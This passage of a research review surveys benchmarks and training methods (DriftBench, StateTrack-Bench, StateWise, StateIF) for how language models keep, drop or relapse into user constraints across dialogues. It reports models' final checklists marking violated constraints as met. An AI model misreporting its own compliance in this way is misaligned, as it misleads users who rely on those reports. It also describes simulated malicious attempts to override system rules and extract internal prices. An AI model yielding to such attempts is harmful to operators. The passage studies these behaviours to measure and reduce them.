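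Part of that gap may come from the checklist at the end of each proposal, which the judge read but the raters did not. The judge may have given credit for the model's own claims of compliance there. The raters also disagreed with one another. On the same 55 proposals, one flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86. Still, the human labels suggest that real violations occur in about a third of pressure runs, which is more than Opus found but far below the highest knows-but-violates rates.

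In a published run on the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in its first reply that it would exclude counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, instead of the required 10,000. It kept the wrong figure to the end and marked the constraint as met in its final checklist, even though the restatement after the fifth turn gave the correct figure. The mistake came before any pressure, so pressure can't have caused it. The model probably copied its own earlier text. A constraint record with the exact number, placed before each reply, might have corrected the error.

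Such checklists don't reliably show whether the output meets the constraints. In the pressure and checkpoint runs of five models, the judges marked 282 constraints as stretched or violated, and 229 of these appeared in the model's final checklist. The checklists marked 196 of the 229 as met and none as broken, with hedged verdicts on 27 and no verdict on 6. But when Opus reviewed 50 of the 282 without seeing the earlier verdicts, it labelled only 6 as departures and 25 as unclear, so some of the checklists may have been right.

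Models usually obeyed prohibitions in DriftBench, unlike the bullet rule in Gamage's tests. Under pressure, proposals failed to satisfy 3.6% of prohibitions but 25.7% of limits on resources such as budgets. Requests for a more ambitious study make it harder to stay within a budget. The 25.7% figure is imprecise because only seven constraints limited resources.

### Checkpoints and warnings

The checkpoint condition is DriftBench's closest test of re-injection. After the second and fourth turns, an extra message prompts the model to write a structured reflection reviewing the brief. Unlike the answer to the probe, this reflection stays in the conversation, so the model receives it again with every later message.

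Kruthof also tested automatic warnings on four models that had high rates. GPT-5.4-mini checked every hard constraint after each of the first five turns. If it found a clear violation, the program added a warning before the next turn, naming the constraint.

The table gives the knows-but-violates rate in each condition, in per cent. GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus judged the other models.

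| Model | Neutral | Pressure | Pressure with checkpoints | Pressure with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 4.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6 | 15.8 | 8.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 18.4 | 19.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0 | 55.4 | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 89.2 |

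Checkpoints made a clear difference only for Qwen and Sonnet, and chance could explain the other changes. Sonnet's result is hard to interpret because many of its final proposals hit the output limit. Among those that didn't, the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20.

The benefit is somewhat larger when measured by average adherence scores. With the same judges as in the table, the mean score across the seven models was 3.66 in the neutral condition, 3.33 under pressure and 3.46 with checkpoints. Checkpoints recovered about 40% of the loss, but half of that recovery came from Sonnet.

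The warnings reduced the rate by more than chance only for Flash-Lite. They raised Sonnet's average score from 2.42 to 2.89 and Llama's from 2.71 to 2.95, but a proposal scoring below 4 still counts as a failure. The model also never received a warning about its final proposal, so it couldn't correct the version the judge scored. In Zhu's ReBIND experiments, by contrast, the model had to use the ledger report to fix the program it had just written.

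At each checkpoint, the model writes its own reflection and can repeat its mistakes, such as the figure of 1,000 residents, whereas a constraint record can keep the user's wording. The last reflection also comes two user messages before the final proposal, while a re-injected record comes just before every reply. The weak checkpoint results therefore don't show that a record before every reply would fail. DriftBench also doesn't test extraction, because the brief already lists the constraints one by one.

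Kruthof's *DriftBench* repository describes a more direct test that pastes the full brief into every turn for some briefs, but the paper reports no results from it.

### Whether the models had forgotten

Kruthof concludes that forgetting doesn't explain why models break constraints they can restate. The timing supports this. When Opus scored two models' proposals turn by turn, Flash-Lite's score fell 0.39 points at the second turn, when the first request for improvement arrived, and only another 0.05 by the fifth. GPT-5.4's score barely changed. When "Continue." replaced the requests, the two models' average adherence didn't fall. If conversation length were the cause, adherence should have fallen with the neutral messages too.

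The restatements are weaker evidence because the brief stays in the input throughout, so the model only has to find it and copy it. As Kruthof acknowledges, the probe doesn't test memory. The question also directs the model to the constraints, whereas a request for more novelty does not. So a constraint could be easy to copy even if it had little influence on the proposal. That would fit the fading that Li and colleagues linked to attention.

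Kruthof kept the conversations to six turns to separate this behaviour from forgetting. None filled more than 6.3% of a model's context window. The results can't show what happens after 50 turns or after compaction.

A conflict between the brief and the latest request is a likelier cause in these conversations, and Kruthof lists it as a possibility. If the request is for another component that doesn't fit the budget, the model has to give up one or the other. Under the system prompt, the brief takes priority, but the models rarely raised such conflicts. Their final messages openly relaxed or renegotiated only 2 of the 282 constraints that the judges marked as stretched or violated. Models given identical messages differed widely, which suggests that training matters. The StateWise experiments test this directly.

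The effect may not extend far beyond open-ended planning. In a pilot with ten coding briefs, Flash-Lite fell short of full adherence in 19 of 20 single replies and 16 of 20 pressure runs. GPT-5.4-mini fell short in 1 of 20 single replies and 2 of 20 pressure runs.

### State integrity over longer dialogues

Zhu and Yuan (2026) make a similar comparison in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, using dialogues of up to 50 turns. In their benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, the system prompt gives a model one constraint, such as answering only with a numbered list of exactly three items, and states that it applies to every response. The user then asks about related topics without repeating the constraint.

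At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, the program splits the conversation into two copies. In one, the model gets the next task. In the other, the program asks it to list all active instructions as precisely as possible. GPT-5.4 judges the reply to the task and passes it only if it completes the task and obeys the constraint.

Each of seven models took 125 tests. Pass rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The average pass rate hardly changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). Zhu and Yuan report that the model could still state the constraint in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini produced 47 of the failures, but the share is similar without it, at 27 of 32 (84.4%).

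A smaller audit in the same paper casts doubt on the 88.6%. It scored the task and the constraint separately for 70 replies. Of the 30 that failed, 13 broke the constraint and 17 followed it but didn't complete the task. The main test may therefore count some replies that followed the constraint as violations. The model could state the constraint in 3 of the 13 cases where it broke it. Gemini stated it in none of its ten tests, although in the main experiment it stated it in 43 of 47 failures.

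Some of these recall failures may be refusals. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a rule but declined to state it. Asking a model to list all active instructions may therefore partly measure how readily it reveals its system prompt.

A longer test gives better evidence because a program checked the constraints directly. It covered the six models other than Gemini and 12 numerical, format and logical constraints. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, 7 of 72 replies broke the constraint, and in all seven cases the model could state it. Five of the seven involved rules that required the model to count something in its own reply. A model can restate such a rule correctly and still miscount, so reminding it may not help much.

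### A record before every turn

Zhu and Yuan also tested two remedies. The first is a single reminder that states the constraint and tells the model to follow it fully again. The second, Structured State Anchoring, shows the model a record of the active constraint at every turn, rewrites the constraint as a condition that a program or judge can check, and allows up to two retries when the check fails. The table shows pass rates at turn 12, in per cent.

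| Model | No remedy | One reminder | Record, check and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 65.6 | 78.4 |

The record on its own accounted for 62% of the improvement and added about 13% to the number of tokens. Checkable wording contributed another 14%, and retries the remaining 24%. (The paper describes these as shares of all lost compliance, but they add up to 100%, and the full method recovered only about half of Gemini's losses.)

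These gains look better than those from DriftBench's checkpoints, perhaps because the tasks are easier to reconcile with the constraint. Each StateTrack-Bench dialogue has only one constraint, and the user doesn't keep asking for a more ambitious answer. Zhu and Yuan also supply an oracle record.

They then tested what happens when the record is out of date. In 35 tests, the user withdrew or changed the constraint. Models that had only the conversation followed the old constraint once. When the program kept inserting the old record, they followed the old constraint 26 times, even though the user's change was still in the history, and with an updated record they never followed it.

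A record placed before every turn can therefore strongly affect the reply, even when it contradicts what the user said more recently. The updated record produced 34 acceptable replies out of 35, compared with 33 for the plain conversation, so its benefit was far smaller than the harm from the outdated record.

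## Training a model to write its own constraint record: StateWise

Zhu and Yuan supplied their constraint records themselves, as Zhu did for ReBIND. In ordinary use, something has to write the record, and the simplest option is to have the answering model do it. Varshney and Yadav tried this in October 2026 by telling Llama-3.1-8B to begin every reply with its own record of live and withdrawn constraints. The model did worse on every measure. Persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, relapse rose by about 0.05, and the share of successful conversations fell by 0.19.

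The test dialogues are short, with four to eight turns and at most three live constraints at a time. In each dialogue, the user changes or withdraws at least one constraint, and in half of them the user also digresses and comes back. All the constraints are format rules that a program can check, such as "no commas", a fixed number of bullets or a closing postscript. Without a record, persistence fell steadily from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 throughout, which agrees with Zhu's finding that relapse doesn't build up with distance.

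Only 0.3% of the self-written records were correct, though a single wrong number was enough to fail a record. The faulty records probably made the answers worse, because the model wrote each one just before its answer and could easily treat a missing rule as no longer in force. Varshney and Yadav conclude that asking the model for the record doesn't work and that a program has to compile it. Their test doesn't establish this, because Llama had to rebuild the whole record and answer the user in a single reply. The ConPACT extractor, also a small model without special training, did far better by examining one message at a time, although it was scored more leniently.

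### What a correct record changed

Varshney and Yadav also gave the untrained model two oracle records. They used 300 dialogues built from six types of constraint that they kept out of all training. A program worked out the correct record from each script and placed it before every user message.

When the record listed only the rules still in force, persistence rose from 0.799 to 0.877 and conversation success from 0.290 to 0.390. Relapse was 0.148, close to the untrained model's 0.130. When the record also listed withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 0.380.

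Listing only the live rules could not remove a withdrawn rule from the input, because the dialogue still contained the user's original request and the replies in which the model had followed it. A record was added to every user message, which suggests that earlier copies stay in the history too. If they do, the input also contains old lists in which the withdrawn rule is still live.

### The conflict with ReBIND over naming withdrawn rules

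Zhu had found that a sentence naming the withdrawn requirement reduced relapse. The table sets the two studies side by side.

| Study and model | What the model received | Dialogue kept? | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBIND, Qwen3-8B | Dialogue alone | Yes | 0.135 |
| ReBIND, Qwen3-8B | Dialogue and a one-sentence tombstone note | Yes | 0.087 |
| ReBIND, Qwen3-8B | Compiled list of live requirements | No | 0.000 |
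| StateWise, Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue alone | Yes | 0.130 |
| StateWise, Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue and a list of live rules | Yes | 0.148 |
| StateWise, Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue, live rules and a "do not follow" list | Yes | 0.380 |

A list of live rules ended relapse in Zhu's tests of ReBIND but left it unchanged in Varshney and Yadav's study, probably because ReBIND replaces the dialogue with its list, whereas Varshney and Yadav added theirs to the dialogue. They report that StateWise beats an "oracle compiled-ledger baseline" on relapse, but this baseline keeps the dialogue, so it lacks the step that probably ended relapse in Zhu's tests.

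Naming a withdrawn rule helped in one study and hurt in the other. The presence of the full dialogue can't explain this, because Zhu also added the tombstone note to a full dialogue. The wording differs, though, as Zhu's note is a complete sentence about the withdrawal, while the "do not follow" list puts the old rules under a heading. When an old rule is a prohibition, such as "use no digits", the heading turns it into a double negative. A model that gives the heading too little weight is left with a list of commands, much like the outdated record in Zhu and Yuan's test.

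Repetition may matter too. Zhu's model received the note once, before its only answer, while Llama received the list with every user message. The tasks differed as well. Zhu's model had written no code before the cancellation, whereas Llama's earlier replies had followed the withdrawn rule and gave it examples to imitate. The two studies also used different models, and neither varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would put Zhu's sentence into the StateWise dialogues and the "do not follow" list into Zhu's scripts.

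Varshney and Yadav's simpler explanation is that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even a negated one, primes a small model to follow it. They infer this from one wording on one model, and Zhu's note is a counterexample to the general claim. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for priming. The study gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X" followed by varying amounts of other text. In most of them, X was more likely soon after the instruction than much later. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negation, because any recent mention of a word tends to make the word more likely.

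Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how banning a word changed its probability in Qwen2.5-7B, also the second model in the StateWise experiments. The ban raised the probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to use the word, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. So a ban sometimes primes the model to use the word, but in most failures it lowered the probability too little.

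The closest test concerns facts that the user has updated. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, asked models for the current value of something, such as the user's preferred way of learning, after one message had described an earlier value as no longer current. Moving that message nearer to the question raised the share of answers with the old value from 14.8% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o never gave the old value. On a related set of dialogues, Llama-3.1-8B gave the old value slightly less often when the message was nearer (2.8% against 3.9%). This is the model whose relapse nearly tripled with the "do not follow" list, so priming by a nearby mention does not seem to fully explain that result.

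Wording had a large effect in the same study. When the old value appeared near the question, Qwen returned it 84.8% of the time if the message could be read as renewing the preference, and 25.5% if the message marked it as historical. The wording of the "do not follow" list is therefore a plausible cause of the problem. Until someone tests other wordings, leaving withdrawn rules out of a repeated list is the safer choice for small models.

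### Learning to write and use the record

StateWise trains the model to write its own record of the user's constraints. Each reply begins with a block that lists the active and revoked constraints, each with its type and settings, and a program removes this block before checking the answer. If a user asked for three bullets and no commas, then withdrew the ban on commas, the block would list three bullets as active and the comma ban as revoked.

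The first stage teaches the model to summarise a dialogue as a record and to answer in accordance with a record. No person has to label the data, because the program that scripts the dialogues tracks every edit. The untrained model writes four candidate replies per turn, and the program keeps the turn if at least one reply follows every live rule and no withdrawn ones. This gave 9,238 examples from 10,723 attempted turns.

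In the second stage, the model trains on its own output. It now writes both the record and the answer, and the program keeps a turn only if the record matches the correct one exactly and the answer passes the same checks. This gave another 9,920 examples.

After this stage, 92% of the records were exactly right on dialogues with the twelve constraint types from training, compared with 51% on the six held-out types. Varshney and Yadav write that the model learns to track constraints "almost perfectly", but this is true only of the types it was trained on, and most of a real user's constraints would be of other types.

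Persistence rose to 0.853 on the held-out dialogues, but relapse nearly doubled, from 0.130 to 0.246. Wrong records could explain some of that increase on unfamiliar constraint types, but they can't easily explain it on familiar ones, where relapse rose from 0.110 to 0.258 even though more than 90% of the records were correct. The model could list the comma rule as revoked and still write an answer without commas.

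The increase in relapse doesn't seem to come from writing records. A version trained on the same kind of dialogues without any record relapsed slightly more, at 0.277, and training on single messages with constraints also raised relapse, to 0.164. As the model got better at obeying rules, it also became more likely to keep applying them after they were withdrawn.

Part of the reason lies in what this kind of training can teach. Ordinary fine-tuning on a good reply y⁺ to a dialogue x reduces

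−log p(y⁺ | x)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reply. The program's check removes bad replies from the training data, but the formula contains no bad reply, so nothing directly lowers the probability of relapsing. The way the program builds the data may have added to the problem. When none of the four candidates passes, the program discards the turn and abandons the rest of the dialogue. Relapse caused about twice as many of these failures as broken live rules did, so the withdrawals that the model found hardest probably dropped out of the training data.

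### Training against relapse

Varshney and Yadav added a third stage to supply the missing signal. They paired two of the model's own replies to the same dialogue, a reply y⁻ that carries out a withdrawn rule and a reply y⁺ that passes every check. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model to prefer one reply to another by reducing

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

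Here p₀ is the model after the second stage, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The quantity falls as the good reply becomes more likely, relative to p₀, than the relapsing one. A further term keeps the good reply likely in absolute terms.

The stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes on the Llama model. About 30% of the pairs contrasted an acceptable reply with one that broke a rule still in force, to keep the model from breaking such rules more often. The table gives the held-out results, including those for versions trained on different pairs.

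| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Success | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.290 | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| Untrained, with an oracle list of live rules | 0.390 | 0.877 | 0.148 |
| After the second stage | 0.327 | 0.853 | 0.246 |
| Third stage, half the pairs reversed | 0.320 | 0.849 | 0.242 |
| Third stage, broken-live-rule pairs only | 0.317 | 0.881 | 0.284 |
| Third stage, relapse pairs only | 0.343 | 0.827 | 0.142 |
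| Third stage, both kinds of pair (StateWise) | 0.370 | 0.834 | 0.094 |

StateWise cut relapse from 0.246 to 0.094, a paired difference of 0.152 (95% interval 0.120 to 0.186). Reversing half of the pairs removed the effect, so it doesn't come from extra training on the same dialogues. Training only on pairs about broken live rules raised persistence and relapse together, repeating the pattern of the earlier stages. But adding those pairs to the relapse pairs reduced relapse more than the relapse pairs did alone. Some of that extra reduction may come from more training, since the combined version trained for 59 steps and the relapse-only version for 41.

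Before preference training, a version of the trained model that named withdrawn rules in its own record also relapsed no more than a version that left them out. This is further evidence that the harm from the "do not follow" list depends on how the text presents the rules and on how the model has learned to use such text.

The relapse measure can mistake accidental compliance for relapse, which matters more once a model trains on it. The program counts a relapse whenever a reply satisfies a withdrawn rule, but a user who withdraws a ban on commas hasn't asked for commas. Varshney and Yadav limit these accidents by counting only rules that the untrained model satisfies by chance less than 5% of the time. However, they measured this on replies with no constraints, and a live rule that asks for two short sentences makes a reply without digits or commas much more likely. Some of the remaining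 relapse may therefore be accidental, and the training could reward a model for conspicuously breaking old rules. On familiar constraint types, StateWise's relapse rate of 0.042 is close to what chance would produce, so the averages show no clear sign of such behavior.

### Tracking a constraint and obeying it

The third stage hardly changed the accuracy of the records. On familiar types, 92% were exactly right before it and 89% after, while relapse fell by more than four-fifths. Varshney and Yadav infer that tracking a constraint and obeying it are separate skills. Their evidence is stronger than Kruthof's restatement test in one respect, because the model wrote the correct record immediately before the answer that did not follow it, so the record was certainly available to the model.

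Kawada found a similar separation in puzzles, but the models there may have been unable to find a valid answer. Writing a sentence with commas is easy, so difficulty is much less likely to explain relapse in StateWise.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the same two models that Varshney and Yadav trained retain information that they fail to use in their answers. They took dialogues in which a model had answered with an outdated value and trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. On average, the classifier gave the correct value a probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the models had retained the information.

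Their attempts at repair support the same conclusion for Llama. Stating the current value just before the question raised accuracy from 41.7% to 65.4%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. Shifting the model's attention from the old values to the current one raised accuracy to 88.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the plain reminder worked better than a cruder version of the attention method, so the weak point differs between models. In these tests the model has to state a fact, whereas a format rule has to shape a whole reply. Still, the results make it more plausible that a model can record a withdrawal correctly and not act on it.

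### A second model, new phrasings and failed tests

Varshney and Yadav repeated the training on Llama with a different random seed and on Qwen2.5-7B, which generated its own training data. They also tested the first trained Llama model on new tasks and wordings.

| Test | Relapse: untrained | Relapse: live-rule list | Relapse: StateWise | Success: untrained | Success: live-rule list | Success: StateWise |
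|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, second seed | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.097 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.443 |
| Llama, new phrasings | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.134 | 0.243 | 0.403 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.144 | 0.163 | 0.260 | 0.357 |

StateWise reduced relapse in every comparison, but the size of the reduction depends on the baseline. The abstract reports a reduction of 8 to 22 points relative to the model after the second stage. On Llama, the supervised training had caused much of that relapse. Compared with the untrained models, StateWise reduced relapse by about 3 to 4 points on the Llama tests with unfamiliar constraints or new phrasings, and by about 9 on Qwen. The second stage hadn't raised relapse on Qwen's held-out dialogues, so all of the reduction there is an improvement on the original model.

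The untrained Llama model scored 0.290 on success in the first set of runs and 0.250 in the second. Random variation alone can therefore shift a score by 0.04, so small differences deserve little weight.

The oracle list's one clear advantage was persistence. On new phrasings it scored 0.919, compared with 0.832 for StateWise, and its success score was also higher. The gap arises because StateWise relies on the model to extract constraints, while the oracle list contains no extraction errors. However, StateWise needs no outside program to maintain a record.

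The study was preregistered, which means that the team wrote down pass conditions before running the experiments. Several failed, and Varshney and Yadav report them all:

- The untrained model's records should have been correct at least half the time.
- After two stages, the model should have had higher success and lower relapse than the untrained one. Its relapse was higher.
- The two-stage model should have matched the oracle list, and should have kept half of its gain when it answered without writing a record. It did neither.
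- Relapse should have fallen below the untrained level on Llama's second seed and on new phrasings. Both narrowly missed, with 95% intervals for the change of −0.056 to 0.004 and −0.068 to 0.000.

The researchers added the preference stage after the supervised approach had disappointed, but they fixed its settings and pass condition before running it, and it passed. This makes the main result more credible than an improvement found without a preset test, although the original plan did not include this method.

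### Losses on other instructions and a compromise

Training on a narrow set of format rules made Llama worse at following other instructions. On IFEval, the share of prompts with every condition met fell from 0.725 to 0.660, exceeding the preregistered limit of a two-point loss. Most of the drop came before the preference stage, since the score was already 0.667 after the second stage. On Multi-IF, a set of 909 conversations in which constraints accumulate over three turns and the user never withdraws one, the third-turn score fell from 0.400 to 0.336.

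The Multi-IF result is more awkward, because following accumulated constraints is close to what StateWise is meant to improve. Most instruction types in these benchmarks are not among the twelve the model trained on, so the gain in persistence may not extend far beyond rules similar to those twelve.

A cheap compromise is to blend the weights of the trained and untrained models:

θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_StateWise − θ_base)

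Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and setting α = 1 gives StateWise. No further training is necessary. The team chose two intermediate values in advance.

| α | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | Held-out success | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.725 | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.885 | 0.152 |
| 0.75 | 0.686 | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.857 | 0.125 |
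| 1 (StateWise) | 0.660 | 0.336 | 0.370 | 0.834 | 0.094 |

The half-and-half model has the highest success and persistence in the table and recovers most of the loss on IFEval, but its relapse rate returns to about the untrained level. Neither blend met the preregistered condition of losing at most two points on IFEval while clearly reducing relapse. The half-and-half model's held-out scores almost match those of the untrained model with the oracle list, so in effect it replaces a perfect external record. The half-and-half model would probably be the best choice for an application whose users often add rules and seldom withdraw them. Varshney and Yadav suggest mixing general instructions into the training data as a better remedy, but have not tried it.

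All of these dialogues are scripted, and a related experiment suggests that the results may not carry over to real conversations. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to keep short notes on facts that change over several sessions. The model then had to answer from the notes alone, which is harder than StateWise's task because it never saw the original sessions again. Its average reward on scripted examples rose from 0.66 to 0.97. On 78 questions about realistic conversations, the number of correct answers rose only from 7 to 13, in a single training run.

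StateWise's record also has only two statuses, active and revoked. Unlike Yang's records, it has no way to represent a temporary exception.

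## Training on instructions that expire, return or depend on conditions: StateIF

A list of active and revoked rules can't represent temporary exceptions, such as "skip the table just this once", or conditional instructions, such as "add a risk note whenever a price comes up". A conditional instruction applies only to some replies, even when the user hasn't changed anything.

Users don't have the authority to cancel some rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and lets a later message supersede an earlier instruction only at the same level. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lets an operator, the business that builds a product on the model, prevent users from changing the language of the replies. If the operator has done so, a user's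 instruction to "reply in English from now on" should have no effect.

Yang designed StateIF, which appeared in November 2026, to train models on all of these cases.

### Six statuses and seven actions

StateIF represents each instruction as an object with eight fields:

i = (id, content, source, origin, scope, status, by, cond)

The source is the system prompt, the user or the assistant, and the origin is the turn (a user message and its reply) in which the instruction first appeared. The field "by" identifies the instruction that caused the latest change of status, and "cond" holds a rule's condition, if it has one.

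An instruction is active while it is in force. It becomes superseded when a later instruction replaces it, revoked when the user cancels it, and expired when its scope ends. A conditional instruction is dormant while its condition doesn't hold. If a user's instruction clashes with a system rule, the system rule stays active and the user's instruction is marked "conflict".

Seven actions change these statuses. Most of the examples below come from Yang's own sample dialogue.

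| Action | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Present results as a table" | The new rule becomes active |
| Override | "Reply in English from now on", after "Reply in Chinese" | The old rule becomes superseded |
| Revoke | "No more risk notes" | The old rule becomes revoked |
| Except | "Skip the table this once" | The old rule becomes superseded. When the exception's scope ends, the exception expires and the old rule is active again |
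| Conditional | "Add a risk note whenever a price comes up" | The new rule is active while the condition holds and dormant otherwise |
| Reaffirm | "Keep using tables" | None |
| Expire | A rule for the next three replies, after the third | The rule becomes expired |

"Superseded" covers both rules that the user has replaced for good and rules that will come back. To tell them apart, a program has to follow the "by" field to the newer instruction and check its scope.

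Yang argues that a priority score couldn't replace these statuses, because a low-priority rule is overridden only when something conflicts with it. If the user has revoked the rule requiring risk notes and no other rule concerns them, a model that treated the revoked rule as low-priority would still add them.

However, the companies' own policies do more than rank instructions by source. The *Model Spec* includes defaults that a user can override implicitly, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Under Askell and Carlsmith's policy, operators can give users more or less freedom but can't take away some of their entitlements. A record for a real product would therefore also need to show which of the operator's rules a user may change.

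### A rule that returns

In Yang's sample dialogue, the system prompt forbids the model to quote internal prices. The user first asks for replies in Chinese and for results in a table, then adds the rule about risk notes at turn 2. At turn 3 the user switches to English. At turn 4 the user wants a paragraph instead of a table, just once. At turn 5 the user cancels the risk notes, and at turn 6 asks for the internal prices directly. Yang's transitions give these statuses, assuming that no price comes up in turns 3 and 4:

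| Instruction | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never quote internal prices (system) | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Reply in Chinese | Superseded | Superseded | Superseded | Superseded |
| Present results as a table | Active | Superseded | Active | Active |
| Add a risk note whenever a price comes up | Dormant | Dormant | Revoked | Revoked |
| Reply in English | Active | Active | Active | Active |
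| Skip the table this once | (none) | Active | Expired | Expired |
| Give the internal prices | (none) | (none) | (none) | Conflict |

The table rule applies again at turn 5, although the user hasn't mentioned tables. A program that always followed the latest instruction would keep writing paragraphs, and at turn 6 it would reveal the prices.

### Three simulated agents

Yang used three language-model agents to produce training dialogues of 30 turns each. At every turn, the user agent picks one of 12 kinds of situation, such as an override that the user only implies, a temporary exception, or a malicious attempt to change a system rule. Two of the 12 involve no conflict and make up 40% of the quota, so that the model also learns when to leave the state unchanged. The user agent then writes the message, often making it harder to interpret by burying the instruction in other text, nesting negations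 or mixing languages.

The instruction agent works out which actions the message triggers and updates the state. A separate reviewer checks the update and sends it back if it contains an error. The accepted state becomes the label for that turn.

The assistant agent writes the reasoning and replies that the student model learns from. It receives each entry in the state as a plain first-person sentence instead of a table row. For example, an entry might record that the user asked for a paragraph at turn 4 but meant it only for that reply. In an earlier version, the agent received the status labels, and 35.4% of its reasoning texts copied one. A student model trained on those texts would have learned to cite labels that it never receives in use.

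For each turn, the program samples five candidate replies and keeps the best one that passes a quality threshold. This left 12,900 of 17,800 turns. Many of the rejected samples were too long for the context limit, so the filter probably removed late turns, where instructions have changed the most, more often than early ones.

StateIF's labels are less certain than those in StateWise, where a program wrote the script, so every edit was known. In StateIF, a language model interprets messages that another model has deliberately made difficult. The reviewer should catch some mistakes, but Yang does not report how often the final labels are right.

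### Writing the state before the answer

At every turn, the trained model starts its reasoning by writing out the current state, then plans the answer. To teach this, Yang first fine-tunes the model on the selected examples, with the instruction agent's state placed at the start of the reasoning. Earlier replies appear in the history without their reasoning, so the model can't copy its previous state and has to rebuild the state from the whole dialogue.

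The model therefore extracts the constraints, updates their statuses and re-injects the result in a single reply. Like other forms of re-injection, this puts the rules close to the answer. Because the model rebuilds the state each turn, a mistake at turn 5 need not carry over to turn 6. But the model has to find every instruction in the full history again, whereas the ConPACT extractor reads only one new message at a time. If compaction has removed an instruction from the history, the model cannot recover it.

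The written state also includes withdrawn rules, marked as no longer in force. Varshney and Yadav found that listing withdrawn rules near the answer greatly increased relapse in an untrained Llama model. Training may remove that effect, but Yang doesn't compare the full state with a list of only the active rules.

### Rewarding the answer and the state

After this first stage, Yang uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One part of the score, the outcome reward, depends only on the answer:

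R = Σ_A wᵢvᵢ / Σ_A wᵢ − λ · Σ_I wⱼ[vⱼ ≥ 0.75] / Σ_I wⱼ

The first term is the weighted average of how well the answer obeys the active constraints A. The second penalizes relapse, measured as the weighted share of withdrawn constraints I that the answer still follows. v is a checker's verdict between 0 and 1, w is the weight of each constraint, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The bracket equals 1 if the verdict is at least 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Properties such as length and language are checked by code, and a judge model scores tone, style and content. Instructions the user has just changed get higher weights, as does a rule on the turn when it returns after an exception.

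To choose training examples, Yang uses a simpler version with equal weights and a penalty factor of 0.2, and accepts answers that score above 0.95. Suppose the answer at turn 6 of the sample dialogue obeys all three active rules but includes the cancelled risk note. It follows one of three withdrawn instructions, so it scores 1 − 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.93 and fails. With five withdrawn instructions, the same mistake would lower the score by only 0.04 and the answer would pass. The program still picks a clean answer if there is one among the five candidates, but in a long dialogue an answer that follows a withdrawn instruction can become a training example.

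The outcome reward also doesn't penalize a model for following a conditional rule when its condition isn't met. These dormant instructions belong to neither A nor I, so a model that adds a risk note to a reply without prices loses no reward.

The second part of the score concerns the reasoning. Its main component is an F1 score that compares the written state with the label and credits each instruction listed with the right status. F1 combines the share of real instructions that the model found with the share of listed instructions that are correct, so a model that listed every sentence in the conversation would score badly. Two further components penalise repetitive reasoning and claims with no basis in the dialogue, such as a revocation that never happened. Yang gives this part of the score a smaller range than the outcome reward so that an accurate state can't outweigh a bad answer.

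### Withdrawn prohibitions

A program can often detect that a model is still following a withdrawn request, because the output contains the risk note or the helper function. It is harder to detect that a model is still following a withdrawn prohibition. After the user lifts a ban on the first person, a reply without "I" may mean that the model is still following the ban or that the reply didn't need the word.

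Yang therefore has a language model sort the withdrawn constraints and leaves out those that only require something to be absent, which make up 37.8% of all inactive entries. Searching for words like "not" would have removed too many, since 60.2% of the constraints with a negation also require something visible, such as "Don't use bullets, write in full paragraphs."

Some replaced rules cause a similar difficulty. If the user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word reply satisfies both limits. Yang doesn't count a reply as relapse if it fully satisfies both the old rule and its replacement. Varshney and Yadav's filter for accidental compliance still lets their preference training use some withdrawn prohibitions. StateIF's outcome reward gives no signal about more than a third of withdrawn constraints, so the model has to learn these from the example answers and the reward for a correct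 state.

### Results

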